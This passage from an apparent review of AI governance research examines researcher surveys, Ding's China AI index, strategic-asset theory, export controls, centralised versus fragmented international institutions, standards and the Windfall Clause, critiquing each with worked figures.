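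The public also rated managing risks from competition between the United States and China as much more important than the researchers did, at 2.52 out of 3 compared with 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggested that researchers might take those risks seriously but doubt that "careful management" by companies and governments would help.

In the 2019 survey, 68 per cent of researchers wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47 per cent in 2016. At least part of the increase may come from a change in how the surveys defined AI safety. The 2016 survey defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing risk, and listed long-term existential risk among its examples. The 2019 survey defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which also improves products. In the 2024 wave of the forecasting survey, 72 per cent supported more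 safety research.

Researchers answered the questions about publication while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing. Only 20 per cent agreed strongly, and respondents were not told whether a reviewer could stop a paper. Eighty-four per cent thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Most researchers' views were therefore compatible with staged release, at least among people who publish at these conferences.

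The researchers also distinguished between kinds of military work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to build such weapons. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to act, but some researchers had already shown that they would. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

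## Historical and country studies: China, strategic technologies and state control

The protest over Project Maven was part of a longer contest between governments, companies and researchers over control of AI. GovAI's researchers studied that contest through the history of earlier technologies, and Ding studied it through Chinese-language documents.

### China's position in 2018

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed for AI industry output of 1 trillion yuan (about $151 billion) by 2030. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) tested the common belief that China was winning an AI arms race under orders from Beijing, along with several other beliefs. He drew on his own translations of Chinese texts, statistics on China and the United States, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

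The Chinese sources showed more variety than was commonly assumed. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared. Ministries, local governments, companies and universities all pursued their own interests. At a seminar in November 2017, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said people should embrace AI and not worry about it excessively, while the head of a Beijing legal institute urged scholars to tackle its legal problems early. State support did not guarantee results. Local governments and state companies invested in business through 911 funds, none of which had yet made a successful exit from an investment.

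Ding compared countries on four drivers of AI development. For each driver, he found measures of a country's share of the world total and averaged them. He then averaged the four results to get the country's score on his AI Potential Index. A score of 100 would mean that one country controlled all of the technology.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
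| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as high as the United States, and the largest difference was in chips. It made only 4 per cent of the world's semiconductors. Four of the ten leading American chip companies, but none of the ten leading Chinese ones, specialised in graphics processing units, the best chips for training AI. China also had half as many AI researchers, and they were less experienced.

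Qi Lu, an executive at the Chinese company Baidu, argued that data mattered most and that China's lead in it would outweigh its other weaknesses. The index can show how much more data would have to matter. If w is the weight of data relative to each of the other drivers, the two countries are equal when

5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9 + 20w = 46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1 + 5.5w,

which gives w ≈ 5.2. Ding put it at "over four times", which is correct but a little low.

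Ding's figures for data are the least convincing part of the index. He counted phone users because he could not find comparable figures for the data each country held, but American companies collect data from users all over the world. Estimates of investment also varied widely. China's share of the world's AI funding was 33 per cent in one source and 6.6 per cent in the one he used. Using the first source's figures for both countries raises China's score only to 19 and leaves the American score at 33.

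The choice to average the drivers matters more. In his research agenda, Dafoe had considered the possibility that progress is only as high as its lowest input. If so, the two countries would be almost equal, with China at 5.8 for hardware and the United States at 5.5 for data. Ding called the index a first attempt and said the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact numbers, but the relative sizes also depend on whether the drivers are averaged.

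### The gap in 2026

American companies still have the best models, as Ding's index would suggest, but Chinese companies are not far behind. In the comparison of open-weight models that SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026, the two models ranked just below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro were also Chinese, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. All three scored about 12 to 14 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison left out Chinese models whose weights are not public. It also measures what models can do, whereas Ding measured the resources for building them, so comparing their scores does not show how fast China has caught up.

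The three leading Chinese models also support his view that Beijing did not direct everything. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlyTek to lead national AI platforms, but none of the models came from those companies. This evidence is limited because the ministry chose them for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging.

The number of phone users turned out to be a poor measure of the data that mattered for language models, because developers could train them on text from the internet. Without the data driver, Ding's scores would have been 16 for China and 42 for the United States, making China look even weaker. The index therefore gave little indication of how close Chinese models would come to American ones.

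Ding later came to think that comparisons of innovation overlook adoption, which matters more. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that a general purpose technology benefits a country most when many industries adopt it. He finds China well behind in adoption, citing regulatory obstacles and its limited uptake of earlier information technologies. Testing his argument requires data on how businesses use AI rather than model scores.

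China's government has since made wide adoption of AI a priority. Kong and Li (2026) describe its "AI+ Initiative" in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, which aims to bring AI into every sector of the economy. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* that since 2017 policy has moved back and forth between promoting growth and tightening control, depending on how China's leaders view the country's technological and economic position.

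### What makes a technology strategic

Governments often call a technology strategic without explaining what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed using the word for assets that need attention from a country's top leaders, because companies and individual military services will not manage them well enough on their own. They summarised the test in a formula:

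strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than the asset's makers and buyers, who therefore tend to ignore it. "Nationalization" here means the extent to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership.

Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a very low score on any one makes an asset unstrategic. Machine guns are important in war, but armies can buy them easily, so they do not need a president's attention. Basic medical research has large externalities, but its benefits spread to rival countries too.

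Nitrates in the First World War meet all three conditions. Germany needed them for explosives and bought them mainly from Chile. If supplies stopped, an importer would lose some business, but the country might lose the war, so importers had too little reason to build up reserves. Britain's naval blockade could also stop Germany's supply while leaving Britain's intact. Ding and Dafoe dated this example 1914 to 1918 because an asset's strategic level depends on circumstances. Germany's need for Chilean nitrates fell as its factories began making nitrates from nitrogen in the air.

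Different parts of AI score differently on the test. A published algorithm may be very important, and its inventor cannot capture all the benefits, but it scores low on nationalization because researchers in rival countries can read the same paper. Advanced chips score higher because few companies make them, buyers have few substitutes, and a government can stop sales to a particular country. Ding and Dafoe listed integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onwards. Connor Wright, who summarised their article in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), concluded that AI as a whole "is not as strategic as you may think".

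Ding and Dafoe gave no units for the three factors, so two officials could use the formula and still disagree. They said the formula could clarify such debates but not settle them. They also used it to examine American competition with Japan in the late 1980s, and found that officials had repeatedly misjudged which assets were strategic. But they made this assessment with hindsight, while an official has to score a technology before its importance is known.

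### Control over the life of a technology

In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) asked how power shifts between the state, companies and researchers as a technology matures. She studied what she called strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and a large effect on national security. She rated seven candidates and chose the first three for case studies, all in the United States.

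| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low |

Her model has three phases. At first the state pays for most of the research, because private investors find it too uncertain. Once there are products to sell, companies provide more of the money and make more of the advances. Finally a few companies dominate the market, and an accident or a case of misuse often leads to new regulation. She dated the phases in aerospace to 1957–1991, 1992–2000 and 2001 onward, and put AI in the second phase from 2013.

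By the last phase, the state has lost much of its technical lead, but its power to make laws has become more useful because there are now specific products and companies to regulate. Researchers lose influence as the work moves from discovery to product development.

Leung therefore predicted that the US government would gain more control over AI and use tools such as export controls. She expected companies to face more legal restrictions and more pressure to serve national defence, with some refusing military work and others accepting it readily. She also expected researchers to lose power, despite recent employee protests.

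Several of these predictions have proved accurate. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In February 2025, Google, which had let its Maven contract lapse, dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Domestic legal restrictions have come more slowly, and the companies' accord of September 2026 is only voluntary.

The success on export controls is weaker evidence for Leung's historical method than it may seem, because American policymakers were already discussing such controls in 2019. She based the model on earlier scholarship and "general intuition", then refined it as she studied the three cases. The model was likely to fit those cases, so AI is its first real test.

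The choice of cases also depended on debatable ratings. Leung rated microprocessors low for security, while Ding and Dafoe considered integrated circuits both economically and militarily strategic. A high security rating would have put microprocessors above aerospace. Chips later became the main target of American export controls on AI. The model may also work less well outside the United States. Ding reported that more than 35 Chinese technology companies had recently set up Communist Party committees to check that their work served the party's aims, which suggests a different relationship between companies and the state.

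### Antitrust and export controls

In slides from a talk, Dafoe (2019) listed a joint project with Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Cullen O'Keefe on the American government's means of influencing AI companies. One of these is antitrust law, which limits monopolies and agreements between competitors, so AI companies that agree on common safety measures could come into conflict with it. In his GovAI technical report *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), O'Keefe examined American precedents to learn how concern for national security might change the usual economic reasons for bringing or dropping a case.

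The history of the telephone company AT&T shows how hard it is to draw a general rule from such precedents. In the early 1950s the Defense Department asked the Justice Department to delay its case against the company, and a settlement in 1956 left AT&T intact. The Defense Department objected to another case in 1981, but AT&T agreed to a break-up the next year. The Korean War, changes in the telephone market or different officials could explain the different outcomes. Someone who knew only the first case might expect the government to protect a large AI company it considers important for defence, but the second suggests it might not.

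In *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019), according to GovAI, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe argued from history that export controls are a poor way to manage technologies like AI, which have both civilian and military uses, unless governments apply them carefully. They thought such controls had a niche role at best.

Cryptography shows why controls on AI software might fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for much of the 1990s but relaxed most of its rules in 2000, partly because people abroad could write or obtain similar programs. Governments have a better chance of controlling chips, which are physical goods and extremely hard to make. The United States restricted chip exports in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. These restrictions also targeted hardware, the driver of AI development in which Ding had found China weakest.

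The controls have probably reduced China's access to the best chips. In its August 2026 sales forecast, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data centres in China (HotHardware, *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, August 2026), though Chinese policy may also be partly responsible. But the controls have not prevented Chinese companies from building strong models. In 2024, DeepSeek trained a competitive model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of controls.

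The remaining gap does not measure how well the controls work, because no one can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. The controls may also have given China more reason to develop its own chips, which Kong and Li count among the foundations of its AI industry. The evidence supports Leung, Fischer and Dafoe's doubts about controls on software and published research more clearly than it supports a general case against controls on hardware.

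### Lessons from nuclear weapons

Matthijs Maas used the history of nuclear weapons to ask whether states could limit military AI. His article *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) is among the affiliates' work that GovAI listed for that year. He drew three lessons:

- Norms that become part of institutions can slow the spread of a weapon.
- Organised communities of experts can help to bring about arms control.
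- Complex systems can fail in ways their operators do not foresee, so a promise to keep humans in control is not enough to make military AI safe.

The lesson about experts is hard to reconcile with Leung's prediction that researchers will lose influence. Both could be right, since scientists might have little power over their employers and still help diplomats design a treaty. Leung excluded nuclear technology from her study because it had too few uses, whereas Maas chose it for its long record of arms control. Each choice suited the question but also influenced the answer, since nuclear weapons are one of the few dangerous technologies that states have worked hard to restrict.

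Having only one case also makes it hard to separate causes. Nuclear weapons may have spread slowly because of international norms, because allies relied on American protection, or because enriching uranium is hard. Similar norms might help with AI if norms were the main reason, but they might achieve much less if the main reason was the difficulty of enrichment, because anyone who gets a model's weights can easily copy them.

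Maas's lesson about accidents depends less on the physical details of nuclear weapons than his lesson about controlling their spread does. The lesson about accidents applies to AI if military AI systems are also complex and act too quickly for people to correct them, and engineers can investigate directly whether they are. The lesson about controlling spread applies better to AI chips than to AI models because chips, like enriched uranium, require rare equipment and expertise to produce.

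## Comparing international institutions: one central body or many

Maas's lessons from nuclear weapons left open what sort of organisation should govern AI internationally. Governments were already arguing about this. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies for guidance. Peter Cihon and Maas both listed GovAI as an affiliation, while Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

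They called governance centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue, and fragmented when a patchwork of organisations covers it, with different scopes, members and often rules. The difference is one of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has authority over most international trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

### Six considerations from history

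Political power counts in favour of a central body. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental bodies have no comparable authority above them, and their policies have sometimes clashed. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. States resolved the contradiction only much later, with the Kigali Amendment. But the WTO example also suggests that a powerful AI body could discourage other organisations from making useful rules.

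A central body should also be cheaper to run and easier to join. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings, reports and staff, which is a heavy burden for poorer countries. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where civil society groups could not attend every meeting and each organisation needed its own machine learning experts, who were scarce.

Speed is one argument for a looser arrangement. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while in the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. However, both sets of tariff talks took place within the same trade regime, and the later one covered many more subjects. The talks show that large negotiations are slow, but not that several smaller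 bodies would have covered the same ground faster.

Central bodies can also be brittle: they may fail to adapt or come under the influence of the interests they oversee. Critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. If a prominent AI body failed, it could discredit better proposals that came later. In a fragmented system, every part would have to fail at once to do the same damage. But fragmentation does not protect against lobbying, since powerful interests, unlike small groups, can send representatives to every forum.

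Demanding rules deter states from joining an international agreement. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew. Cihon and colleagues thought this problem would be especially difficult for AI, because the leading AI powers had resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. Smaller agreements might let these states accept some limits, such as rules for testing autonomous weapons, without having to accept all the others.

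The remaining two considerations could favour either arrangement. One is forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired result. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a United Nations (UN) trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when talks stalled in the UN forum on conventional weapons. They obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

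Policy coordination is easier when one body has the whole mandate, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. For example, many regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO. This took decades, which may be too long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

### A conclusion that depends on design

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist for now, and recommended monitoring it to see whether the various bodies were organising themselves or were inadequate. In a companion article in *Global Policy*, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), they applied the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence and reached the same conclusions.

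A government cannot decide from these articles whether to support a particular proposal, because too much depends on the proposal's design. Cihon and colleagues deliberately discussed centralisation in the abstract. They suggested that separate modules, regular renegotiation and rules that expire could make a central body less brittle, but they did not design one. *Foundations for the future*, a 2021 paper on building AI institutions, divides the design problem into an institution's purpose, geographical reach and capacity.

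The historical method is also limited, because Cihon and colleagues chose cases to illustrate each consideration and did not weight the six considerations. They recognised that the WTO is hard to interpret, since its strength may come more from American support than from its structure. If powerful states oppose a rule, a new institution might only complicate the dispute.

Their plan for monitoring is easier to apply. Researchers would check whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps as new problems appear. To do this, they could survey experts, map which organisations cite one another and use software to look for contradictions between texts.

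### Standards as a way to coordinate without a new body

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) had already proposed using existing organisations. The paper examined two that were writing technical standards for AI, meaning agreed specifications for a product or a way of working. One was a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The other was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association.

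Each country's standards body appoints experts to the ISO/IEC committee's working groups, which draft standards, and the national bodies vote on the drafts. Members seek consensus but do not need unanimity, and they expect participants to give technical reasons for changes. The IEEE lets interested individuals join most of its AI working groups directly. Cihon thought the ISO/IEC committee would have more influence, because governments already wrote ISO standards into their regulations and he found no examples of them doing this with IEEE standards.

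How easily a standard spreads depends on who benefits from it. Cihon distinguished standards that users want to follow anyway from those that somebody has to enforce:

| | Standard for a product | Standard for a process |
|---|---|---|
| Users gain by following it | Wi-Fi connections | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Somebody has to enforce it | Paper from sustainable sources | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

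A laptop maker follows the Wi-Fi standard because its laptops would otherwise be useless on most networks. A factory that reduces pollution pays the cost while other people get most of the benefit, so it needs another reason to act. The environmental management standard ISO 14001 provides one through audits and a certificate that improves a company's reputation with regulators. By 2017 there were more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying a site could cost over $100,000. Cihon acknowledged that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

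Trade rules and purchasing can spread a voluntary standard further. If ISO published a standard for making AI products fail safely, a WTO agreement would require countries that regulate such products to use it where it was effective and appropriate. Governments could also require it in the software they buy, as the US Defense Department does with some ISO standards, and multinational companies could require it of their suppliers. A company that has to comply in one large market may then comply everywhere and lobby other governments to impose the same rule on its rivals. DuPont, for example, lobbied for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States had regulated them.

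Enforcing standards through the WTO works less well for research. The WTO agreement covers only products and related processes, countries can depart from it for urgent safety or security reasons, and few disputes under it have ended successfully. Cihon therefore did not expect an enforced safety standard for basic AI research unless the AI community made a concerted effort to create one.

He still considered standards a promising route to coordination. The organisations and their procedures already existed, and both the American and Chinese governments had made international AI standards a priority. Rival laboratories could also show, without revealing their research, that they followed the same safety practices. If governments later agreed a treaty, they could write existing standards into it, as they had done in a treaty on safety at sea.

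Of the leading AI laboratories, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee linked to the ISO/IEC group, and none sat on the British one. Cihon advised laboratories to learn how the process worked, send researchers to the committees and develop their own standards that ISO could later adopt, as it had adopted Adobe's PDF format. The Partnership on AI could become a liaison organisation, which can propose standards and nominate experts but cannot vote.

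He suggested starting with two standards. The first, a safety standard, would require researchers to complete a checklist before a project, recording what the system should do, how they had made it robust and how they would check it. High-risk projects might later need outside certification and real-time monitoring of large-scale computing. The second standard would measure AI systems' capabilities the same way everywhere, so that an international agreement could refer to them.

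### What became of the standards strategy

ISO and IEC published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and Anthropic and other companies have since obtained certification. This supports Cihon's belief that process standards could reach leading laboratories. But the certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI risks, not that any particular model is safe.

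*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reported that international work still focused on market efficiency and ethical concerns, which is the gap Cihon had described. The paper cites his 2019 report for this point, so it is not independent evidence that the gap remained.

Standards can delay a law as well as help to spread it. The European Union (EU) gave them a larger role in its AI Act of 2024, under which regulators presume that a company following the official European standards meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, which was one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing to delay the law's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported.

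Cihon also expected standards to become more political. He pointed to 5G mobile networks, where companies and their home countries profit if a standard includes their patents. Brookings (2024) later found that the United States, China and the EU all considered standards critical to their AI strategies. It warned that government involvement could undermine the research-driven process that makes standards useful. That risk is a problem for Cihon's strategy because it relies on governments to spread standards and on independent experts to make them credible.

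### Defenders of overlapping institutions

Many later writers expected several institutions to govern AI, and some welcomed this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described a growing expectation that overlapping bodies would each govern particular uses and effects of AI. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, whose work Cihon and colleagues discussed, argue that many centres of authority can try different policies and learn from the results. *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem* (2021) similarly favours a mix of international principles, national laws and industry norms, though it raises concerns about "jurisdiction shopping".

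The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* goes further, presenting 2025 as the year when debate turned from the ideal of coherent global rules to the reality of fragmented ones. This may describe the politics well, but fragmentation can persist without working well. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, report that experts at a recent meeting thought it could cause problems unless somebody deliberately mapped and coordinated the different efforts.

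One reply from legal scholarship is that any fixed structure may become outdated. In his later book, the subject of the Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas warns that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics. This strengthens the earlier point about brittleness, but it also applies to a network of treaties if each one is hard to amend.

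### Doubts about the nuclear and climate comparisons

People who want a central AI body often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether the nuclear material in a country matches what the government has declared. An AI inspector would have no such material to count, because people can copy a model's weights without using up the original. Dafoe also pointed out that a harmless AI system can often do a dangerous task with little change. Advanced chips would be an easier target, as they are for export controls. An agency that tracked them would know who could train large models, but it would not know what those models could do.

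Climate bodies are a better precedent for scientific advice. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, draws on them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientific advisory panels succeed when governments accept them as legitimate and scientists remain free from political pressure.

But climate scientists can compare measurements over decades, while evidence about an AI model may be out of date within months. The UN's new scientific panel on AI described a related problem in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

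### What governments had built by late 2026

Cihon and colleagues were right that fragmentation would persist. Governments have created many more bodies and agreements since 2020, but no central regulator.

| Body, process or law | Since | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 2023 | Varies by summit | Issue non-binding declarations |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | 2024 | Ten founding members, without China | Compares methods for testing models |
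| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | States that choose to join | Sets binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | EU member states | Sets binding rules for the EU market |
| UN scientific panel | 2025 | Independent experts | Assesses the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2025 | UN member states and other groups | Discusses cooperation |
| US-China dialogue | 2026 | The two governments | Discusses advanced AI |

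These efforts show the trade-off between breadth and depth. All UN members can join the Global Dialogue, but it cannot bind them. The EU can enforce its rules, but only in its own market. The Council of Europe convention is binding, but its negotiators left out national security and let each country choose how to deal with private companies. At the first summit, in Britain in 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration that imposed no obligations. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding text.

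The history of the UN panel and dialogue supports the claim that new institutions take a long time to create. Member states proposed the two bodies in September 2024, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, about 21 months after the proposal. It responded faster to the break-in at Hugging Face, publishing a brief by 21 September, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. This suggests that a body with a limited advisory role can react quickly once it exists.

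### Which costs of fragmentation have appeared

Duplication is the clearest problem with having many institutions. *AI Technologies and International Relations* notes that almost every international and regional organisation seems to have its own AI initiative, and that these are hard to track. In standards alone, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lists four organisations in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*: ISO, IEC, the IEEE and itself. A British official quoted in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* wanted standards bodies to coordinate to avoid duplicating one another's work. These observers confirm that the problem exists, but they do not measure how much it burdens poorer countries or civil society groups.

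There are also early signs of forum shopping. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stubb preferred an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the proposal because they were more focused, the Romanian outlet DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. A smaller forum could help the proposal move forward, as one did with landmines, or leave it with weaker rules and fewer members.

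The call's signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. No existing body does all of this, and the call is evidence of that gap. But fragmentation may not be the main cause, because a central institution would also need the consent of powerful states. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

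Direct contradictions between rules, like the one over hydrofluorocarbons, are less visible so far, perhaps because few AI bodies impose obligations that could conflict. *Mapping global AI governance* finds that international organisations have tended to handle AI within their existing frameworks, which could make conflicts more likely as their rules become stricter.

Some bodies have begun to coordinate. The UN panel must present its findings at every Global Dialogue, and Secretary-General António Guterres supported exploring a new institution that builds on existing mechanisms. But agreement on its form is still distant. After the first dialogue, its co-chairs reported that views differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second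 dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must seek governments' agreement on priorities before a UN review that September.

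## Proposals for companies: profit sharing, verifiable claims and cooperation

Companies can make commitments without waiting for governments to agree on an institution. From 2019, GovAI's researchers, often working with people at OpenAI and DeepMind, studied commitments that AI developers could make alone or together. The best known is the Windfall Clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. According to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's page *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom first proposed the idea and GovAI developed it. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a promise could say and whether a company could legally make it.

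### Why an early promise is cheap

If machines can do most work more cheaply than people, wages may fall while the owners of the machines grow richer. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a few companies might dominate the market, because AI systems are expensive to build and cheap to copy. Governments could tax these companies, but taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, so someone who lost her job in a country with no AI companies might get nothing. The researchers considered this future unlikely but not implausible, and wanted a remedy only for that case.

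A promise to share a windfall costs a company little if the windfall is unlikely and far off. The researchers give the example of a company that in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting each payment by 10 per cent for every year of delay, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

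The usual way to discount at 10 per cent is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.08 billion. The result depends far more on the other assumptions than on this choice of method. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of success, the promise would cost ten times as much. If the profits were 10 years away instead of 41, with the chance still at 1 per cent, it would cost about $21 billion.

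In return, a company might gain goodwill, recruit more easily and face less risk that a government would seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than those with a poor one. They also describe a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits selling uranium for the first atomic bombs. Fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

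### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measured a company's yearly pre-tax profits as a share of world output, because a profit that looks extraordinary today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. They suggested four bands, each with its own rate, as an illustration that others could improve.

Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives world output for 2026 as $123.6 trillion, a projection by the International Monetary Fund. With that figure, the bands are:

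| Profits as a share of world output | Profits in 2026 | Share of this band to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $123.6 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $123.6 billion to $1.236 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.236 trillion to $12.36 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.36 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $123.6 billion, 1 per cent of the next $1,112.4 billion ($11.1 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $764 billion ($152.8 billion). The total is $163.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its profits.

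Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1 per cent band lets everyone practise while the sums are small, and payments made then would help to show a court that the company meant to be bound. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, in the second band or higher. They found no company in history that had reached the third.

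Because the clause counts profits year by year, a company could owe much less by spreading them out. It would owe $243.9 billion on $2.4 trillion of profit made in one year, but only $21.5 billion if it spread the same profit evenly over two years. A company that spends all its income on growth may report no profit, however valuable it becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a clause based on a company's stock market value looked especially promising, because managers can't push that value down without upsetting shareholders. But under such a clause, a company could owe money in a year when it made no money.

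### Directors' duties and the courts

The directors of an American company must act in its interests, so it is unclear whether they may promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Its courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, but they expect gifts to be reasonable. They use the limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative bands, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2026 would owe about 15 per cent of its profits, well above that limit.

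A court should judge a promise to share profits by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, as courts already do with stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but nobody could have known in 2005 how much the options would bring. The analogy is persuasive if a windfall is a remote prospect, but weaker if the company already expects one when it signs.

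The promise also has to bind a company that later changes its mind. Under American law, it would be an ordinary contract if the recipient organisation promised something in return, such as setting up aid programmes. Even without that, courts often enforce pledges to charities. Shareholders who objected would normally have to sue within three years of the signing, so they could not wait for the profits to appear. O'Keefe and colleagues still warned that courts might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

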